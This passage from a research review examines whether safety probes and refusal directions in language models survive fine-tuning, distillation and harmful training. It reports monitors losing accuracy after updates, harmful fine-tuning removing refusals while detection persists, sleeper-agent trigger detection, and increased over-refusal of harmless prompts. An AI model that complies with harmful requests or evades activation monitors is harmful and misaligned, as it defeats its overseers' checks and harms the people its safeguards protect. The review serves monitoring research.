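The three invented successors below all have a rotation of 30 degrees, so cos θ is 0.87. In the base model, d is 2 and the AUC is 0.921.

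| Change in the successor | Old probe's separation | Old probe's AUC | Own probe's separation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference turns but keeps its length | 1.73 | 0.890 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| The old difference stays, and a new one appears at right angles to it | 2.00 | 0.921 | 2.31 | 0.87 |
| The same, but prompts within each class vary twice as much along the new direction | 2.00 | 0.921 | 2.08 | 0.96 |

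In the second successor, the old probe works exactly as well as before. Training only added a difference between the two classes at right angles to the probe's weights, and such a difference does not change its score. A new probe could also use this difference, so the old one captures only 87 percent of the separation now available. In the third successor, the added difference is too noisy to help a new probe much, so the old one captures 96 percent.

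For the distilled models, Tsatsos calculated that the old probe kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation, while the angles alone predict 0.82 to 0.86. He suggests that part of the rotation is in directions that don't affect the probe's output. That fits the third successor, but the fraction could also be high because the successors' own probes, used for comparison, are weak. Each has several thousand weights trained on at most 400 prompts, so it may be much worse than the best possible probe. On OR-Bench, the old probe outperformed the Qwen2.5-Math chat model's own probe.

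The pattern may also be due to chance. It rests on only four averages (p = 0.035). In the chat models, the share kept was above the prediction in two cases and below it in two.

These results do not guarantee that a probe will transfer between siblings, which Fetterman's drift probe had to do. The safety direction turned 35 degrees from the base in Llama's distilled successor and 24 degrees in its chat successor. The two siblings' directions could be anywhere from 11 to 59 degrees apart, depending on which way each one turned.

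### What the probe detects

Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that sees only the text, as short sequences of characters. On XSTest the text classifier had an AUC of 0.728, at least 0.15 below every base model's probe. On OR-Bench both did worse, and the gap narrowed to between 0.03 and 0.20:

| Base model | Probe's AUC on OR-Bench | Lead over text classifier | Toxic prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
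|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% | 0% |

The probes rarely flag ordinary instructions, but they flag 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so they evidently respond in part to how alarming a request sounds. In Llama, the probe adds little to what a text classifier can detect on these prompts.

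Moving a probe to a successor model increases false alarms. In the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of the harmless but alarming prompts. The AUC doesn't show this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If training raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same while more prompts crossed the threshold. Anyone reusing a probe therefore has to set a new threshold for the successor, which still requires some labelled prompts.

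The probe's threshold also needs to be reset for a new set of prompts. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the base models' probes caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

Tsatsos did not intervene in the models or measure their replies, so even a perfect transfer would show only the weakest form of inheritance, which is that the class is still readable.

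### Lighter training that damages probes

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a less encouraging result for two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan trained probes for four properties, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and counted how often the unchanged probes lost at least 0.05 AUC. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, caused such a loss in 1.9 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for LoRA fine-tuning and 54 percent for QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model.

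Each of the 2,520 cases is one combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample, so many of them are near-duplicates. But the gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this duplication to explain.

How often a probe failed depended heavily on what it detected. Quantization accounts for only 16 of the 768 large losses, which lets us work out the rates for fine-tuning alone:

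| Property | Large losses after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Personal information in the prompt | 82–86% |
| Harmful request | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situation (synthetic prompts) | 28–31% |
| Safe or unsafe XSTest prompt | 8–12% |

The most stable probe used XSTest, the same prompts Tsatsos used to train his. His results may therefore overstate how stable probes for harmful requests are in general.

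XSTest probes can also perform worse after fine-tuning. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained them on the 3B and 7B chat versions of Qwen2.5 and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes' average AUC fell by 0.048 to 0.098.

Puzzlingly, a few hundred examples did more damage than the 800,000 that DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The choice of layers may partly explain this, since Tsatsos picked one that worked well in the base model, while the other two studies averaged or pooled results over six fixed layers.

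Token position may also matter. Duan probed only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply, and training on replies could change activations most at that position. His XSTest probes also started from a median AUC of 0.993, so their AUC could drop more than that of Tsatsos's probes. Running both procedures on the same parent and child models would show which difference matters.

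In most of Duan's failures, the information was still there. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC in the 42 cases he checked. He also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model and fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped vector:

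> score = w · (A h(new)) + b

This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan used a lenient criterion, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half of the lost AUC, but the privacy and harmfulness probes recovered nearly all of it. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information to a different direction, which a failed transfer alone could not have shown.

### Truthfulness and refusal in the same models

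In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) add the intervention that Tsatsos's study lacks, though for truthfulness instead of harm. They used the direction that separates true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B as a probe on Meta's chat model. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the chat model's own probe.

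They then added or subtracted the direction inside the chat model to make it call false statements true and true ones false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete and confident reversal, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the chat model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. The chat model's answers evidently still respond to the direction it inherited, which is stronger evidence of inheritance than a probe's ability to read the class from the model's activations.

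A direction for refusal did not carry over in the same way. Du and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, then tested whether the resulting direction controls refusals in the chat model:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
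| The chat model itself | 1% | 100% |
| A version of Llama with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| The base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction barely affected the chat model. It worked in one respect on the version with only supervised fine-tuning, where adding it made the model refuse 85 percent of harmless requests.

These results seem to conflict with Tsatsos's. Both studies compare Llama-3.1-8B with its chat version and subtract activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones. Yet Tsatsos found a rotation of only 24 degrees, while Du and colleagues report very little similarity.

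One explanation is that Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction that best controlled refusals. If the search picked different places in the two models, the directions could differ even if training had changed little at any one place. The two studies also used different prompts. The models may also detect harm in similar ways but act on it differently, and a direction chosen for its effect on refusals would reflect how they act on it.

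Training a model to refuse a question doesn't necessarily remove the answer from its activations. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) trained probes on base models to predict numerical answers to questions that the models' chat versions normally refuse, such as a country's average IQ. The probes sometimes also predicted the answers that the chat versions gave when jailbroken. They worked less well for questions about political figures and invented names.

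### Transfer between related and unrelated models

Results for sparse autoencoders are similarly mixed. Tsatsos reviews two studies that trained autoencoders on base models and tested how well they reconstructed the chat versions' activations.

Kissane and colleagues (2024) replaced the activations at one layer of a chat model with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, then measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained. In Mistral-7B, an autoencoder trained on the base model preserved 98.85 percent of that ability, compared with 99.01 percent for one trained on the chat model. But in the first-generation Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

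Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstructions were 7 to 8 percent worse across pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. The base model's features remained relevant in the chat versions but activated in different patterns. A feature can therefore transfer well enough to reconstruct activations while its meaning shifts.

Comparisons with unrelated models help show how much of this transfer depends on descent. Tsatsos cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger in one such model also worked in models with different hidden goals if they shared its base model, but not in models built on a different base.

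Bakker and Louizos found the same limit when they moved ordinary probes between the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a probe from one can run on the other, but the transferred probes did no better than chance on trivia questions. When an ordinary probe works in another model without adjustment, the most likely reason is that the two models inherited the same internal coordinates.

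The main purpose of their study is to make probes portable between unrelated models. They describe each input by its distance from a few hundred shared examples, called anchors, instead of by its raw activations:

> r(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a1)), angle(g(x), g(a2)), …]

Here a1 and a2 are anchors, and g joins the residual-stream vectors from every layer into one vector. With 300 anchors, an input is represented by 300 numbers in every model, whatever the model's size, so a probe trained on one model can be used on another. The new model has to process the anchors once, but its outputs don't need to be labeled.

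Bakker and Louizos tested the anchored probe on detecting unsafe exchanges. On one dataset, its average AUC was 0.949 when they trained and tested it on the same model, and 0.864 when they transferred it from another. On a second dataset, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. The refusal training that damaged the ordinary XSTest probes had less effect on anchored probes, whose scores fell by between 0.001 and 0.042.

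When an anchored probe works on another model, it suggests that the two models arrange examples in similar ways, even though their coordinates differ. It is not evidence that one model inherited anything from the other, because anchored probes can work between independently trained models.

A probe can also fail to transfer to a model that still contains the information. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct had an AUC of only 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached 0.787.

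## Refusal: how detection leads to a response, and what further training changes

A probe can show that a model represents a request as harmful, but the model's reply also depends on what later components do with that information. Frank (2026) illustrates this in *How Alignment Routes* with his earlier study of politically sensitive questions. Probes separated sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 94 to 99 percent accuracy in four chat models, even on question categories missing from the probes' training set. Yet the models responded very differently. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94 percent of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88 percent and refused in 12 percent. Phi-4-mini most often evaded the question.

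Further training could make a descendant differ from its parent in the same way, changing the response while leaving detection intact. Researchers therefore have to test detection and response separately.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two kinds of request could represent either harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They studied Llama-2-Chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt. The chat template's markers, which end the user's turn and begin the model's, separate these positions.

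At each layer, the researchers averaged the states for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then compared the state h of a wrongly handled request with the two averages:

> score = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

At the last token of the request, the states grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests mostly had positive scores even if the model answered them, and harmless ones mostly had negative scores even if the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, the states grouped instead by whether the model refused.

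Zhao and colleagues also took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse them, in up to 94 percent of cases with the harmfulness direction and 100 percent with the refusal direction. Because both directions caused refusals, the researchers used another test to distinguish them. They asked the models whether each request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction shifted the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

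The result for the harmfulness direction is good evidence that this direction affects the models' judgement of harm. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so this direction may make "No" more likely whether or not it changes the judgement. Still, the two directions have opposite effects, so they are not interchangeable.

### Looking for the head that starts a refusal

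Frank tried to find the components that turn detection into a response. He analysed Qwen3-8B, a chat model with 1,152 attention heads, on 120 pairs of prompts, each with a politically sensitive prompt and a control that has the same sentence structure. According to Frank, the detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16, head L17H17 then starts the response, and later heads such as L22H7 and L23H2 strengthen it. He calls L17H17 a gate and the later heads amplifiers.

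His main test, activation interchange, patches one head's activations in both directions between the two prompts of a pair. It measures how likely the model is to give the answer it gave to the control prompt. Let ℓ(x) be the average negative log-likelihood per token of that answer after prompt x, which is low when the answer is likely. With s for the sensitive prompt and c for the control,

> gap = ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)
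>
> necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s, with the head's activations from c)] / gap
>
> sufficiency = [ℓ(c, with the head's activations from s) − ℓ(c)] / gap

Frank averages each quantity over the pairs before dividing. For example, suppose ℓ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control, so the gap is 2.0. If replacing one head's activations on the sensitive prompt with those from the control lowers ℓ from 3.0 to 2.9, the head's necessity is 5 percent. If the reverse replacement raises ℓ from 1.0 to 1.04, its sufficiency is 2 percent. Frank treats a head with both effects as a candidate for starting the response, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a candidate amplifier.

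He ran this test on only ten heads in Qwen, so a head outside the ten might have a larger effect. To choose them, he ranked all the heads by direct logit attribution, then weakened the detection direction inside candidate heads and kept the ten with the largest effects. L17H17 was sixth on that list but had the highest combined necessity and sufficiency. When he randomly flipped the signs of the pairs' results 10,000 times, no combined score was as high, so the effect is very unlikely to be noise.

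### Why direct logit attribution misses L17H17

Frank applied direct logit attribution to the difference between refusal words and the first word of the control's answer. By this measure, L17H17 ranks 292nd and contributes less than 1 percent. If it acts by sending a signal to heads in layers 22 and 23, its effect on the answer appears in their contributions instead.

Frank found evidence for this when he ranked heads by how much they write along the detection direction. L35H25, in the last layer, ranked highest overall, and L17H17 ranked second among the heads in layers 0 to 17. However, a low direct contribution does not identify a gate, because the amplifiers he tested also contribute less than 1 percent each.

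To test whether the later heads depend on the gate, Frank knocked out L17H17 by setting its output to zero, then recalculated the direct contributions of six later heads. Five fell and one rose. In a smaller check on 20 pairs, knocking out L17H17 reduced the later heads' contributions by an average of 10.5 percent, compared with an average of 3.9 percent and a maximum of 7.7 percent for random heads at similar depths.

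He repeated the analysis in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B:

| Model | Proposed gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | L13H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

One result in Phi does not fit Frank's account. He calls L16H13 the model's top amplifier, but its contribution rose when he knocked out the gate, L13H7. If L16H13 amplified a signal from the gate, its contribution should have fallen.

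### How much one head matters

All of these effects are small. Frank's figures for Qwen imply a gap of about 4.9 nats per token, of which swapping L17H17 closes about 0.06. We would expect a larger effect from a gate that every refusal has to pass through. Backup heads may hide some of the effect, and MLP blocks provide other routes. On a separate measure, the most important MLP layers had necessity scores of 5.2 to 8.7, while L17H17 scored about 2. Frank describes the head as a trigger within a distributed process and says it does not determine the response on its own.

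The gap may also measure more than refusal. By an automated count, Qwen refused only 9 of 120 political prompts outright. The control's answer is about a different subject, so it would be less likely after the sensitive prompt even if the model answered both questions freely. Frank reports that L17H17 attends to the sensitive term, and the head may partly carry the question's subject. Swapping the head's activations between two harmless questions on different subjects would show how much of the effect is specific to sensitive content.

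The effects on generated text are mixed. In Phi, people labelled 33 responses for each condition. The model refused all 33 prompts without intervention and 32 when Frank disabled the proposed gate. Disabling a group of heads within a single layer left 30 refusals. Only interventions across several layers had a large effect. Intervening on one group of ten heads left 8 refusals, and intervening on another group of 26 left 14. In Gemma, intervening on whole groups of heads changed only one of 30 refusals. Frank did not test whether disabling L17H17 changes Qwen's generated answers.

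The clearest behavioural evidence therefore comes from one model, where refusal depends on heads spread over several layers. Frank also screened nine other models and found candidate heads with necessity scores of 1.0 to 4.7 percent, but ran no knockouts on them. In Llama-3.3-70B, two screening methods selected heads 51 layers apart, L26H40 and L77H47. None of the comparisons is designed to test a model against its own descendant, so they don't show whether fine-tuning preserves a gate.

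### Refusal written in the last layers

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) place the step that produces the refusal near the output. They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Most of its layers have many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token.

They found a direction for harmful requests that was nearly the same in all six languages they tested. At layer 11, the average cosine similarity was 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The difference between the model's states when it refused and when it complied was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. The size of this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, although part of this growth may reflect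 larger activations near the output.

A gradient-based estimate located the net effect in layer 18. The experts in that layer had a score of +9.5, towards refusal, while the attention heads had a score of −8.9, against it. Halving the output of those heads made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered.

Kompella and Mahajan also argue that refusal builds up while the model writes its answer. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass did not make a refusal word more likely. Adding it at every generated token made the model refuse 65 percent of harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, compared with about 13 percent for a random direction of the same size.

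The single-pass result is weak evidence for the argument. Even without the intervention, the refusal word had a log-probability of −38 at the output, so its probability was effectively zero. The model may have been about to write its reasoning, and then a modest push would not have made a refusal the next word. The repeated intervention shows that the harm direction can cause refusals, but it also applies a much larger total push.

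They found a similar organisation in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where experts in layer 47 promote refusal and attention in layer 40 suppresses it. Direct logit attribution assigned almost no role to attention there, much as it ranked L17H17 low in Frank's study.

These late layers are consistent with Frank's result at layer 17, because he was looking for where the response starts, and his direct attribution also pointed to heads near the output. The findings differ more in the type of component, since Kompella and Mahajan attribute much of the final step to MLP experts, which Frank did not break down into individual features.

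### Three ways to train the same base model

The components behind refusal may also depend on how developers teach a model to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three training methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B:

- supervised fine-tuning on example replies
- the same, with written reasoning before each safety decision
- ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies

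This gives three siblings for each base model, trained with matched settings. The first two methods used the same 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO needed pairs of replies, so the researchers gave it a different set of 11,179 prompts. Any difference between ORPO and the other methods could therefore come from the data.

The researchers used patching to find the components with the largest effects. In the table, components with positive numbers support refusal, and those with negative numbers work against it.

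| Base model | Example replies | Replies with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head L30H25 (−0.33) | MLP block 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLP blocks |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly over heads and MLP blocks | MLP blocks 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Spread evenly over heads and MLP blocks |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLP blocks | MLP block 31 (−0.36) | MLP block 32 (+0.48) |

Sibling models can evidently differ in which components matter most for refusal. In Llama, the most important component changed from an attention head to an MLP block when the researchers added reasoning to the training examples. But in Gemma and Qwen, a faster gradient-based method estimated effects for several MLP blocks that had the opposite sign from those found by patching, so a block's apparent role can depend on the method.

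The refusal directions also differed. In all three families, the direction in the model trained with reasoning was further from the other two directions than they were from each other. The models with and without reasoning were trained on the same prompts, so different training data cannot explain this, but the point of measurement might. A model trained to reason first does not refuse immediately after the prompt, so a direction measured at the end of the prompt could capture the start of its reasoning instead. Measuring the direction again just before the written decision would show whether the models refuse in different ways.

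These results also suggest that refusal training alone can change a model's leading components, which may explain part of the difference between Fetterman's two chat models.

### Whether the refusal direction comes from the base model

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) directly compares a base model with its descendants. The study uses OLMo-3-7B because Ai2, the model's developer, releases checkpoints from pretraining and from the later training stages.

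Reblitz-Richardson computed a refusal direction in both the base and the chat model by subtracting the average activation on one set of requests from the average on another. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155. This is higher than chance would produce, since 95 percent of matched random comparisons were below 0.070, but most of the chat model's direction was new. The base model's direction stabilised during the last stage of pretraining without moving closer to the chat model's.

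Directions for moral content in stories and other texts changed much less. Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and preference training and reinforcement learning barely changed them. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that chat models inherit their representation of moral content but acquire most of the refusal direction after pretraining.

Moral content in a story differs from harmfulness in a request, so this contrast does not directly compare detecting a harmful request with refusing it. The study also suggests that the connection between moral content and refusal varies between models. In tests on 42 pairs of requests, about three quarters of what influenced refusal in OLMo-3 lay outside the moral directions. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded more broadly to moral content.

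Token position may explain part of the large angle. Reblitz-Richardson defines the chat model's refusal direction at the template token just before the reply. A base model's training does little to teach it what that token means, so comparing the two models at that position could exaggerate how much refusal depends on new training.

The same problem affects one result from Du and colleagues, who found that the base Llama's refusal direction had little effect on Meta's chat model. Their search selected layer 11 in both models, but the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in the chat model. If neighbouring tokens carry different information, as Zhao and colleagues found, part of the apparent change comes from comparing different positions.

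Position cannot explain all of their results, though. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, the search selected the same layer and the last token in both the base and chat versions, yet Du and colleagues still describe strong transfer from a base model as an abnormal case. The smaller rotations of 17 to 35 degrees that Tsatsos found concern the detection of unsafe requests, not the control of refusals.

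### Detection after harmful fine-tuning

If detection and response are separate, fine-tuning that removes refusals might leave detection intact. Zhao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores at the last token of each request hardly changed.

Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for the refusal representation. Both representations appear to survive while the behaviour changes, which complicates the idea that detection is especially durable. However, the researchers' score is a mean over all layers, so it could stay nearly constant even if training strongly altered the last few, where, according to Kompella and Mahajan, refusal is written.

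Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found more change. They fine-tuned five chat and code models on 300 harmful examples. For three of the models, they trained separate probes before and after fine-tuning to distinguish harmful from harmless cybersecurity requests. The probes' late-layer AUC stayed above 0.97 in all three models, although compliance with the harmful requests in one benchmark rose from 8–31 percent before fine-tuning to 97–98 percent after.

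Across all five models, Tian and colleagues found the following changes:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening with a refusal, on harmful requests | 0.52–0.92 | 0.03–0.07 |
| Average angle from the original harmfulness direction | 0° | 54.4° |
| Average share of harmless XSTest prompts refused | 4.3% | 59.0% |

The researchers trained a new probe for each checkpoint, so the high AUCs do not show that a probe from the original model would still work. Section 8's bell-curve formula gives a rough estimate of how much the original probe's AUC would drop. If the harmfulness difference kept its length and only rotated, an AUC of 0.97 would fall to about 0.86 at 54.4 degrees and to about 0.75 at the 69 degrees measured in Llama-3.1-8B. The actual drop could be smaller, as it was for Tsatsos's probes, but a developer would have to check before reusing a probe.

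Tian and colleagues trained their probes on the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that states group by whether the model refuses. If the 54.4-degree angle was also measured at that token, it may partly reflect a change in refusal. This could explain why Zhao and colleagues found so little movement in harmfulness at the earlier token.

The strangest result is that the models refused more harmless prompts after harmful fine-tuning. They answered most harmful coding requests but refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSTest, many of which contain alarming words. Training evidently did not remove their ability to refuse, though it may have changed which inputs lead to a refusal. The two benchmarks cover different subjects, however, so they cannot show that one model reversed its behaviour on comparable requests.

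Further training can also remove only part of a refusal. After training on another harmful dataset, one of the models was still fairly likely to begin its replies with a refusal. In 83 of 110 cases, it began by refusing and then produced harmful content. A test that checks only the first few words would count those replies as refusals.

Tian and colleagues found that between 44 and 55 percent of neurons associated with safety became less active after fine-tuning. They interpret this as suppression, but about half of the neurons would become less active if the changes were random.

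The evidence supports a limited version of the claim that models still detect harmful requests after they stop refusing them. After light harmful fine-tuning, a newly trained probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests in models that no longer refuse the harmful ones. These studies did not trace the heads or connections that produce the signal, so it is less clear whether the original detection mechanism survives. Fetterman's account of Foundation-Sec, in which evidence of malice persists while the label changes, leaves a similar question open.

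To settle the question, researchers could apply the original harmfulness probe, unchanged, to one model before and after harmful fine-tuning, at both token positions that Zhao and colleagues used. They could then patch the original model's states into the fine-tuned model at each position and layer. If refusals returned only when they patched the later token, the fault would be in a step after detection. If patching the request's own tokens restored them, the fine-tuning would have changed the information that detection uses.
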